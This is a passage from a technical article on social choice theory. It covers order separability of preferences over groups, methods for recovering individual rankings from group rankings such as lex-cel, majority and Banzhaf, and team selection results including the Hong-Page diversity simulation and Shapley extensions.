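When no committee beats all outsiders, a rule might instead choose the one with the most majority wins. That can lead to a committee that everyone likes less than another. In this example, five voters elect two people from fourteen candidates, and E and F are groups of five candidates each:

| Voter | Ranking | Why {a, c} is better than {b, d} |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a > b > F > c > d > E | a is above b, and c is above d |
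| 2 | c > b > E > a > d > F | c is above b, and a is above d |
| 3 | E > a > d > F > c > b | a is above d, and c is above b |
| 4 | a > b > c > d > E > F | a is above b, and c is above d |
| 5 | F > c > d > E > a > b | c is above d, and a is above b |

Both b and d beat all ten candidates in E and F, so {b, d} has 20 majority wins over outsiders. Lainé and colleagues arrange the rankings within E and F so that no other pair has more than 19. The pair {a, c} is well behind because a loses to everyone in E and c loses to everyone in F. Yet all five voters must prefer {a, c} to {b, d} if their preferences satisfy order separability. {b, d} is elected because b and d beat ten candidates who are in neither committee.

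## Can the ranking of individuals be recovered from preferences over groups?

An observer who knows someone's preferences over groups can recover their ranking of individuals if the preferences satisfy order separability. One comparison between S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j} shows how the person ranks i and j, no matter who else is in S. Without order separability, the result may depend on who else is in the group, and the observer needs some way to weigh conflicting comparisons.

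### What one comparison reveals

Suppose a college prefers {a, c} to {b, c}. Under order separability, a ranks above b, and the college would prefer a to b alongside anyone else. If the college were indifferent between the two pairs, the strict form would imply that a and b tie, while the weak form would leave their order unknown.

A comparison between groups that differ in two people reveals less. If a chooser prefers {w, x} to {y, z}, the observer can rule out only the rankings in which {y, z} dominates {w, x}. That eliminates 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four people, and no two people appear in the same order in all of the remaining 16.

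An observer who can choose the questions can rank ten people with at most 25 comparisons. The observer places people in the ranking one at a time, repeatedly comparing each newcomer with someone in the middle of the range where the newcomer could still belong.

Checking that order separability holds takes far more work. There are C(n, 2) ways to choose i and j, and 2ⁿ⁻² groups S that contain neither, so a full check takes C(n, 2) × 2ⁿ⁻² comparisons. That is 24 for four people, 11,520 for ten and almost 50 million for twenty.

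If preferences are transitive, checking people who are next to each other in the ranking is enough. For example, suppose a, b and c are ranked in that order, and we want to compare a with c when b is their companion. Replacing b with a in {b, c} gives a better group, {a, c}, and replacing c with b improves it again, to {a, b}, so {a, b} is better than {b, c}. Checking only neighbours reduces the number of comparisons for four people from 24 to 12, but ten people still require 2,304.

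### Does the voter have a ranking of candidates?

Benoît and Kornhauser point out that a separable preference over assemblies generates exactly one ranking of candidates, but that ranking doesn't determine the preference.

In their 1999 paper, Benoît and Kornhauser show that voters' preferences over assemblies are generally not separable if voters judge assemblies by the legislative or economic outcomes they expect. There may then be no ranking of candidates to recover. In one of their later examples, a voter's favourite and least favourite assemblies both include the same candidate.

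### Inference when the companions vary

In practice, observers often can't compare two individuals while keeping their companions the same. If {a, c} beats {b, d}, this may be because c is better than d. But if {a, d} also beats {b, c}, it seems natural to conclude that a is better than b. Spiegler (2001), in *Inferring a Linear Ordering over a Power Set*, calls this rule of thumb "cross inference".

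The conclusion is correct under order separability. If b ranked above a, we would have

{a, d} ≻ {b, c} ≻ {a, c} ≻ {b, d} ≻ {a, d},

which is impossible. The two observed comparisons give the first and third steps, and order separability gives the others.

Spiegler studies the rule with whole groups in place of a and b, assuming a complete ranking without ties. If the companions never belong to the groups being compared, the rule is always valid exactly when strong independence holds.

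Overlap can make the rule fail even with additive utilities. Suppose a physician wants to know whether swimming or eating broccoli improves fitness more. Swimming adds 5 points, eating broccoli adds 4 and not smoking adds 3. Patient 1 doesn't smoke and patient 2 already swims, but the physician knows neither fact.

| Prescriptions | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Fitter patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
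| Broccoli for 1, swimming for 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 | The one told to eat broccoli |
| Swimming for 1, broccoli for 2 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 4 = 9 | The one told to eat broccoli |

Although swimming is better, broccoli wins both times because telling patient 2 to swim changes nothing. Spiegler proves that with three or more items and no restrictions on overlap, the rule gives wrong answers for every strict ranking of sets.

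### The social ranking problem

An observer may still want to rank two people even if the comparison between them depends on who else is in the group. Moretti and Öztürk (2015), in *On social rankings and their properties*, use the term "social ranking" for a rule that turns a ranking of groups into a ranking of individuals. They don't assume responsiveness, because people or things may interact. For instance, two treatments that each help a patient may cause serious side effects together.

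One of their examples is a manager who ranks every possible team of three employees:

{1, 2, 3} ≻ {3} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1} ≻ ∅.

Employee 3 seems to be the most valuable, but it is unclear whether 1 or 2 deserves a promotion. Order separability fails, since 2 is better than 1 alone but worse than 1 alongside 3. Three well-known solutions weigh this evidence differently:

- Ceteris paribus majority compares S ∪ {i} with S ∪ {j} for every group S that contains neither person. Each S counts as one vote, and the person with more wins ranks higher.
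- Lexicographic excellence, or lex-cel, starts with the best group, or the best groups if several tie, and counts how many of them each person belongs to. If the counts are equal, it moves to the next level, and so on until there is a difference.
- The ordinal Banzhaf score counts the groups that a person improves by joining and subtracts the groups that the person makes worse.

| Solution | Evidence on employees 1 and 2 | Ranking |
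| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceteris paribus majority | 2 wins alone, and 1 wins alongside 3 | 3 first, 1 and 2 tied |
| Lex-cel | The best team with only one of them is {1, 3} | 3 > 1 > 2 |
| Ordinal Banzhaf score | 1 scores 0 and 2 scores 2 | 3 > 2 > 1 |

Employee 1 improves the empty team and {2, 3} but makes {2} and {3} worse. Employee 2 improves every team except {3}. The solutions in *Lexicographic solutions for coalitional rankings based on individual and collective performances* (Béal, Rémila and Solal, 2021) would also favour employee 2, because they compare people working alone and use larger groups only to break ties.

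The right solution depends on the purpose. Lex-cel favours people who belong to the very best teams, while the Banzhaf score favours people who improve many teams, even if only slightly.

The choice is even harder when there are several rankings of groups, such as one for research in economics, one for mathematics and one for teaching. Suzuki (2026) shows in *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals* that, under three natural ways of relating such rankings, lex-cel cannot be extended to this case without losing some of its basic properties.

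### Majority cycles

Ceteris paribus majority may not produce a ranking at all. In an example by Moretti and Öztürk with four people, the single people rank 2, 1, 3, and the pairs rank

{2, 3} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {1, 4} ≻ {3, 4} ≻ {2, 4}.

The groups {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4} tie. The table shows who wins each comparison.

| Companions | 1 against 2 | 2 against 3 | 1 against 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
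| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| The third of persons 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Person 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Majority | 2 | 3 | 1 |

So 2 beats 1, 1 beats 3 and 3 beats 2. Order separability rules out such a cycle, because it makes all votes between any given two people have the same result.

### Recovery from a complete preference

*Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024) studies solutions that respect desirability, an older idea from game theory. Person i is strictly more desirable than person j if replacing j with i never makes a group worse and sometimes makes it better. Ceteris paribus majority and lex-cel both rank i above j in that case.

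This explains why both recover the ranking from any complete preference that satisfies order separability. The majority result is immediate. For lex-cel, suppose i ranks above j and the strict form holds. Then replacing j with i strictly improves any group that contains j but not i. So the best group containing exactly one of them must contain i, and no group with j but not i can tie with it. The weak form is also enough, because desirability requires only one strict improvement and an extension rule always ranks {i} above {j}.

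Ravier and colleagues test whether the original ranking of individuals can be recovered from preferences over groups built with five of the extension rules described earlier: minmax, maxmin, leximin, leximax and the Borda sum. They prove that ceteris paribus majority and lex-cel always recover it. The ordinal Banzhaf score does so for the first four rules but not for the Borda sum.

The Banzhaf score fails because it measures whether people improve the groups they join, not how good they are. Under the Borda sum, everyone except the last-ranked person improves every group they join, so they all get the same score. The same problem arises whenever the chooser considers every addition an improvement. Under leximin, by contrast, a newcomer improves a group only if they are better than all its members, so with three people the scores are 4, 0 and −2.

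Conversely, no extension rule can reconstruct every preference over groups from the ranking of individuals that a social ranking method returns, because there are more rankings of groups than of individuals.

### When some groups are missing

An observer who knows how the chooser ranks all one-person groups already knows the ranking of individuals. Recovering that ranking is harder when many groups, including some one-person groups, are missing from the data. Some groups may be missing because they are hard to compare. Suzuki, Aleandri and Moretti (2026), in *Consistencies in Social Ranking*, give the example of research teams, where small groups of co-authors and very large collaborations may call for different standards.

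Ravier and colleagues prove that lex-cel can then return the exact reverse of the true ranking. Suppose a > b > c > d, but the observer sees only

{b, c, d} ≻ {c, d} ≻ {d}.

All five extension rules agree with these comparisons. But lex-cel returns d > c > b > a, because d belongs to all three groups, c to the best two, b only to the best, and a to none. It treats a's absence from the data as a sign of poor quality.

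The Banzhaf score can also put people in the wrong order. Under minmax and maxmin, it never puts the worst person first unless the best person ties for first. Under leximin and leximax, this is guaranteed only if the observer sees some group both with and without the best person. For example, under leximin, an observer who sees only that {d} is better than ∅ gives d one point and everyone else none, so d ranks first even if d is the worst person.

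Ceteris paribus majority never reverses the order of two people under any of the five rules. If i ranks above j, then S ∪ {i} is at least as good as S ∪ {j} for every S, so no S gives j a vote. Missing groups can only remove votes for i, so the worst possible result is a tie. This argument uses only the weak form of order separability, so it also applies to choosers who satisfy it but follow none of the five rules.

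### How often does recovery succeed?

Ravier and colleagues ran simulations with random rankings of four or eight items. They extended each ranking with one of the five rules, removed some of the groups at random and applied the three solutions to the rest. They made 10,000 runs for each setting and counted a run as a success only when a solution returned the original ranking exactly, with no false ties.

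Lex-cel did particularly well with four items and few groups, while ceteris paribus majority did better with eight items. No solution recovered a ranking of eight items from minmax or maxmin preferences when fewer than 60% of the groups were available. Under the Borda sum, the ranking was recovered in more than half the runs with only 20% of the groups.

The ranking of individuals is hard to recover from minmax and maxmin preferences because these depend only on a group's best and worst members. To tell the fourth and fifth of eight people apart, the observer needs companions who are all better than both or all worse than both. Only 15 of the 64 possible groups of companions, including the empty one, meet this condition.

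When Ravier and colleagues instead counted the pairs each solution failed to order correctly, ceteris paribus majority looked worst if only a few groups were available. This measure treats a tie as an error, and ceteris paribus majority returns many ties when it has little information. Breaking its ties with lex-cel gave better results than any single solution under leximin, leximax and the Borda sum, while the Banzhaf score was the better tie-breaker under minmax and maxmin.

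The simulations also covered groups of a fixed size, as in team sports. The Banzhaf score is useless here because no observed group is another observed group plus one person. When every group of size k is available, the other two solutions always recover the ranking from leximin, leximax and the Borda sum. Ravier and colleagues prove that they also recover it from minmax and maxmin when k is at most half of n, rounded up.

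The table gives the success rates for groups of four from eight people under leximin, when only some of the 70 groups are available.

| Groups available | Lex-cel | Ceteris paribus majority | Majority, then lex-cel for ties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 0.8% | 0% | 9.6% |
| 21 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 56.8% |
| 28 | 4.3% | 65.2% | 93.4% |
| 35 | 8.8% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| 63 | 65.4% | 100% | 100% |

Lex-cel remains unreliable even when only seven groups are missing, because one missing group near the top can change its result. The combined method is the most successful, but it loses the guarantee against reversals because lex-cel may break a tie the wrong way.

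An observer can use transitivity to do better without taking that risk. If the majority results put a above b and b above c, then a must be above c, even if no available comparison shows it directly. For pairs from four people under leximin, ceteris paribus majority had no successes in the simulations when four of the six pairs were available. But in 6 of the 15 ways to choose those four pairs, the available comparisons put a above b, b above c and c above d, and transitivity then gives the whole ranking.

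The fixed-size results are less reliable for rules that produce ties. Under the Borda sum, the published tables show lex-cel succeeding in all 10,000 runs with five of the six pairs available. That cannot be right if one pair was missing, because without {a, b}, lex-cel ranks c above a. The figures make sense if the simulations counted tied groups as one item, because {a, d} and {b, c} tie and five items would then be the complete ranking. The Borda sum's advantage in these tables may therefore come partly from how the simulations counted groups. Leximin and leximax don't have this problem, because neither rule produces ties between groups of the same size.

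## When do preferences over groups violate order separability?

Preferences over groups violate order separability when the better of two people makes the worse addition to some group. This can happen when people share skills, depend on one another or get in one another's way. It can also happen when the chooser wants a particular mix of people.

Suppose a translation agency receives 10 requests a week for French, 6 for German, 4 for Polish and 1 for Greek. Translator a speaks French and German, b only French, c only Polish and d only Greek. Each has time for every request in their languages, and the agency values a team by the number of requests it can handle. Alone, the four translators are worth 16, 10, 4 and 1, so the agency ranks them a > b > c > d.

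| Already on the team | Total with b | Total with c | Total with d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| a | 16 | 20 | 17 |

Because a already covers French, b adds nothing to a group that includes a, so the agency prefers both {a, c} and {a, d} to {a, b}. Of the 24 comparisons that order separability requires for four people, four reverse the ranking of individuals. These compare b with c and b with d in groups that include a, both with and without the fourth person.

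### Overlap without a reversal

Overlapping skills don't always violate the condition. Suppose b also speaks Dutch, which brings in 5 requests a week. Then b alone is worth 15, and {a, b} is worth 21, well below the sum of their individual values, 31. But b now adds 5 to a team with a, while c adds 4 and d adds 1. Adding the better person again gives the better team, and all 24 comparisons satisfy order separability.

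The preference still isn't additive. Translator b alone ranks above {c, d}, 15 to 5, but {a, b} and {a, c, d} tie at 21, which violates strong independence. As with complementary skills, order separability fails only if the overlap reverses a comparison of two people.

### Why the better person can be the worse addition

Overlap causes the violation in the agency's case, and objects can overlap as well as people. Moretti and Tsoukiàs (2011), in *Ranking Sets of Possibly Interacting Objects Using Shapley Extensions*, describe a hiker who ranks a bottle of water above a bottle of orange juice and the juice above a sandwich. With room for two items, the hiker may still prefer water and a sandwich to the two heavy bottles. They also mention geneticists who rank genes by how strongly each one individually differs between patients and healthy people. The top genes may be redundant, so they need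 not be the most informative set.

Complementary roles can have the opposite effect, making someone who looks useless alone the best addition. In Olszewski and Vohra (2012), *Team selection problem*, each person has an output of their own and raises every colleague's output by some proportion. In one example, a mentor produces nothing but adds five times each colleague's output. The other candidates include people who produce 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and everyone costs 1 to hire.

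The person who produces 1/8 is better than the mentor when each is alone, but the mentor is better when joined with the person who produces 1/2, because the total is then 3 rather than 5/8. This reversal violates order separability. The best team is the mentor and the two most productive people, with an output of 4.5 at a cost of 3. None of the three would be worth hiring alone, so membership separability fails too.

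A chooser may also care about the mix of people in a group for its own sake. A dean whose two best applicants are both physicists may take the best physicist and a weaker historian, even if none of them affects anyone else's work.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, define a similar problem for preferences over decision rules, which specify what to do in every possible case. They call a priority inseparable in a given case if it favours one option when the other cases are decided one way and the opposite option when they are decided another way. The other cases correspond to the other members of a group. Their weaker notion of separability requires only that the priority always favour the same option, as order separability does. Perfect separability also requires the size of the advantage to stay the same, as it does with additive utilities.

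In one of Flanigan and Si's examples, someone has two gifts to distribute and wants each of two people to receive one, so who should get the first gift depends entirely on who gets the second. They prove that questions about one gift at a time cannot reveal this preference, because the two possible recipients of the other gift call for opposite answers, which cancel out. A voter who wants a two-seat committee to include both parties has the same problem if the ballot asks about one seat at a time.

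Finally, people can make a group worse by quarrelling with its members or by drawing them away from their work. Olszewski and Vohra study the second problem in a model where researchers form their own teams and share the output equally. The team with the highest output per person forms first.

Suppose a, b and c would produce 15 together, which is 5 each. Newcomer d produces 1 alone but 11 with a, which is 5.5 each, and no other team would give its members as much. If the university hires d, a leaves b and c to work with d, and b and c produce only 2 in total without a. The university's total falls to 13. Hiring e, who produces 0.5 alone and works with nobody, would raise the total to 15.5. So d alone is better than e alone, but adding e to a, b and c is better than adding d.

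### Do the best problem solvers form the best team?

If team performance satisfies order separability, the ten best individuals form the best team of ten, because they dominate every other team of ten. A single better team of ten therefore shows that the condition fails. Hong and Page (2004) found such teams in a computer simulation, reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

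*Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (Thompson 2014) describes and repeats the simulation. The task is to find the highest of 2,000 values arranged in a circle. Each problem solver is a list of three different step lengths from 1 to 20, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible solvers. A solver tries its steps in order, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none of the three does. Its ability is the average value it reaches over all starting points. The simulation compares a team of the ten best solvers with a team of ten picked at random, and the random team does better.

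Thompson prints one team of each kind, and the lists help explain the result. The ten best solvers overlap, like the two French speakers at the agency, and use only 10 of the 20 step lengths between them. Three of them, [10, 6, 17], [17, 10, 6] and [6, 10, 17], have the same steps in different orders, so they get stuck at exactly the same points. The ten random solvers use 19 of the 20 step lengths, which leaves far fewer points that can stop all of them.

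Hong and Page attributed the random team's success to its diversity, which they measured by counting the positions in which two lists differ. Thompson's random team scored 131 out of a possible 135 for diversity, and the ten best scored 120. But when Thompson built teams with the maximum diversity score, they performed worse than the median of 200 random teams. The measure is a poor guide to overlap because it treats [10, 6, 17] and [17, 10, 6] as completely different.

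Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which Thompson considers trivial. Its solvers come from a pool with unlimited copies of each type. It assumes that the best type sometimes fails, that all types together always succeed, and that extra copies of one type add nothing. With six types, fifty random draws include every type more than 99.9% of the time. The fifty best of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the best type, which perform no better than one. The random fifty therefore do better, but this has little bearing on an employer choosing among applicants who can't be copied. Thompson also found that the theorem needs the extra assumption that no two points have the same value.

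*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives counterexamples that arise when some of the theorem's assumptions are dropped, and proves a rival theorem in which ability matters more than diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the original models and concludes that they give no reliable evidence about when diversity beats ability. Which matters more seems to depend on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites earlier research which found that diversity matters more when groups estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more in difficult technical or mathematical problems.

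The simulation remains a valid example of a team task that violates order separability, but these criticisms undermine its use as evidence that such violations are common among real teams.

### Can a different individual score select good teams?

The problem may be how the chooser ranks individuals. If someone's solo performance is a bad guide to their value on a team, another score might work better. Kleinberg and Raghu (2015) study this possibility in *Team Performance with Test Scores* for contests, in which each member makes an independent attempt and only the team's best result counts.

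One of their proofs contains an example in which the ranking of two candidates reverses. A steady candidate always scores 1, while a gambler scores 4/3 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2/3. The table shows each candidate's expected result with different partners.

| Partner | With the steady candidate | With the gambler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1 | 2/3 |
| Another steady candidate | 1 | 7/6 |
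| A star who scores 2 half the time and 0 otherwise | 3/2 | 4/3 |

A second steady candidate adds nothing to the first, while the gambler sometimes does better. Beside the star, a reliable fallback is more valuable.

Therefore, no method of scoring individuals can always select the best team. If the gambler scores higher than the steady candidate, a team with the star gets 4/3 when it could get 3/2. If the steady candidate scores higher, an employer choosing from two steady candidates and a gambler gets 1 when 7/6 is possible. So for any scoring method, there is a pool of candidates from which the best team does at least 9/8 times as well as the team the method selects.

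Choosing people by average performance can do far worse than that. Suppose an employer must pick ten people from twenty candidates. Ten of them always score 1.01. The other ten each have a one in a thousand chance of scoring 1,000 and otherwise score 0, so they average 1. Choosing by average gives a team with an expected best score of 1.01, while a team of the other ten would have an expected best score of almost 10. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that the best team of k people can be up to k times as good as the k people with the highest averages.

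They propose scoring each candidate's potential instead, which for a team of k is the expected best result if the candidate could make k independent attempts. In the last example, each gambler has a potential of almost 10 and each steady candidate only 1.01. The best possible team is always less than 30 times as good as the team of the k candidates with the highest potential. This guarantee is weak for small teams, but it holds for teams of any size. When team performance is the sum of every member's result, choosing the candidates with the highest average performance gives the best team.

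For some kinds of teamwork, no individual score comes with such a guarantee. Suppose a team's value is the number of different perspectives its members bring, and people come from eleven families of eleven. Each family has eleven perspectives that no other family shares, and each member lacks a different one of them. Everyone brings ten perspectives, so all 121 people tie as individuals. Yet ten members of the same family bring only 11 perspectives, while ten people from different families bring 100.

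Whatever scores a test assigns, some family's lowest scorer does at least as well as the lowest scorer in each of the other ten families. Every member of that family therefore scores at least as high as those ten people. If the applicants are those ten people and ten members of that family, choosing the ten highest scorers can fill the group from that family alone. Kleinberg and Raghu prove a similar result for teams whose value comes from pairs who work well together.

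### What do ratings of individuals show about teams?

Studies of team formation often start from people's ratings of one another. Wright and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Mechanism Design for Team Formation*, assume that each person's preferences over teams are additive and that nobody has a negative value. Their reasons are that many data sets record non-negative values for individuals, and that additive utilities are the most natural way to turn these into preferences over groups. Earlier studies of team formation and course allocation made the same assumption.

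One of their data sets, from 1956, contains 17 students' rankings of one another by friendship. Another counts the emails that 32 researchers sent one another in 1978. Nobody in either data set compared two teams, so the data can't show whether preferences over teams are additive or satisfy order separability.

Wright and Vorobeychik count an outcome as fair to a student who envies another team if removing one member of that team would end the envy. When students took turns choosing one teammate or joining a team, the outcome was fair to 68% of them by this standard. When a few students, in random order, chose whole teams, it was fair to only 36%. These percentages assume that a student values a team at the sum of their friendship ratings for its members. If two of a student's friends can't stand each other, the sum may overstate how much the student would enjoy a team with both.

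To test order separability directly, researchers would have to ask people to choose between the same two teammates several times, changing the rest of the team each time.

### Substitutability in matching

Matching theory does not require order separability. It is enough for colleges or firms to have substitutable preferences, meaning that they never drop a chosen applicant just because others withdraw.

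Responsiveness in Roth's sense implies substitutability. Suppose a college with q places has responsive preferences without ties. Then it always chooses its q highest-ranked acceptable applicants, or all the acceptable ones if there are fewer than q. It could improve any other class by removing someone unacceptable, filling an empty place with an acceptable applicant, or replacing someone with a higher-ranked applicant who was left out. Now suppose the college chooses i and some other applicants withdraw. Nobody new ranks above i, so i is still among the top q and the college still chooses i.

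The translation agency is a counterexample to the converse. Suppose again that b speaks only French, that the agency has two places, and that each translator costs it the equivalent of half a request.

| Available | Hired |
| --- | --- |
| a, b, c, d | a, c |
| a, b, c | a, c |
| a, c, d | a, c |
| a, b, d | a, d |
| b, c, d | b, c |
| a, b | a |

The agency hires both members of any other pair. Nobody in the table loses a job when someone else withdraws, so the agency's preferences are substitutable although they violate order separability.

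Deferred acceptance works because preferences are substitutable: if a college rejects an applicant from a small pool, it would also reject them from any larger pool that includes everyone in the small one. The college therefore never regrets a rejection when new applicants arrive, and the outcome is stable for the same reason as with responsive preferences. The clearinghouse needs more information than it does with responsive preferences, however, because a ranking of individuals no longer determines which group a college would choose.

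Overlapping skills don't guarantee substitutability. Suppose seven languages, numbered 1 to 7, are in equal demand, and an agency can hire two of these translators:

- w speaks 1 and 6.
- x speaks 1, 2, 3 and 7.
- y speaks 4, 5 and 6.
- z speaks 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The agency hires x and y, who together cover all seven languages. If x withdraws, the best remaining pair is w and z, who cover six, so y loses the job too. Complementary roles violate the condition more directly. In Olszewski and Vohra's example, without the mentor, the two people who produce 1/2 and 1/4 are no longer worth what they cost.

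### Keeping the individual ranking on average

Moretti and Tsoukiàs propose a condition that allows some reversals, provided the individual ranking still holds on average. They use the Shapley value from game theory. Let v(S) be a number for how good group S is, with v(∅) = 0. If people join a group one at a time in random order, a person's Shapley value, φ, is the average amount by which they raise v when they join.

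For n people, the difference between two Shapley values is

φ(i) − φ(j) = Σ w(S) [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})],

where the sum covers every group S without i and j, and w(S) = |S|!(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!. These weights add up to 1, so the formula is a weighted average of the same comparisons that order separability requires. If order separability holds, every term has the same sign and the Shapley values rank people as the individual ranking does.

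In the original agency example, the Shapley value splits each language's requests equally among the people who speak it. The four translators get 11, 5, 4 and 1, in the same order as their individual ranking, because b is more useful than c when a is absent.

But these results depend on the numbers as well as the preference. Suppose we add 10 to the value of every group worth 20 or more. This changes no comparison between groups. All these groups contain both a and c, who share the extra 10 equally, so c's Shapley value rises to 9, above b's, which stays at 5. Moretti and Tsoukiàs therefore call a preference over groups a Shapley extension only if the Shapley values follow the individual ranking for every choice of numbers that represents the preference, so the agency's preference is not a Shapley extension.

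Their three-person example passes it:

{1, 2, 3} ≻ {3} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {1} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ ∅.

Person 2 is better than person 1 when each is alone, but worse when each is joined by person 3. Because {1, 3} and {2, 3} both rank between {2} and {1}, the utility gap between {2} and {1} is larger than the gap between {1, 3} and {2, 3}, whatever utilities we use to represent the ranking. The Shapley value gives the two gaps equal weight, so it ranks person 2 above person 1.

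Lucchetti and colleagues extend the idea to averages with other weights. In this example, the ranking still holds exactly when joining an empty group has at least as much weight as joining both other people. The weights can represent an employer's uncertainty about who else will join, so an employer who expects a new hire to work alone at least as often as with both others can follow the individual ranking despite the reversal.

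For more people, Moretti and Tsoukiàs give a condition that resembles dominance and is sufficient for a Shapley extension. For any two people i and j, with i ranked higher, it compares the groups of each size that contain i but not j with those that contain j but not i. The best group with i must be at least as good as the best with j, the second best at least as good as the second best, and so on.

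In one of their four-person examples, the individual ranking is 4 > 3 > 2 > 1, but {1, 3} ranks above {2, 3}. {2, 4} ties with {1, 3}, and {2, 3} ties with {1, 4}. So if we pair 1 and 2 each with 3 and 4, the better pair with 2 ties with the better pair with 1, and the worse pairs also tie. Person 1 is the better partner for 3, and person 2 for 4.

Such a balance depends on who is in the pool. If person 4 leaves, nothing offsets the reversal that occurs when person 1 or 2 joins person 3. Moretti and Tsoukiàs give values for the remaining groups under which person 1 has a Shapley value of 3 and person 2 has 1.5, although person 2 is still better alone. They also prove that if adding someone never makes a group worse, the Shapley ranking can match the individual ranking in every smaller pool only if order separability holds.
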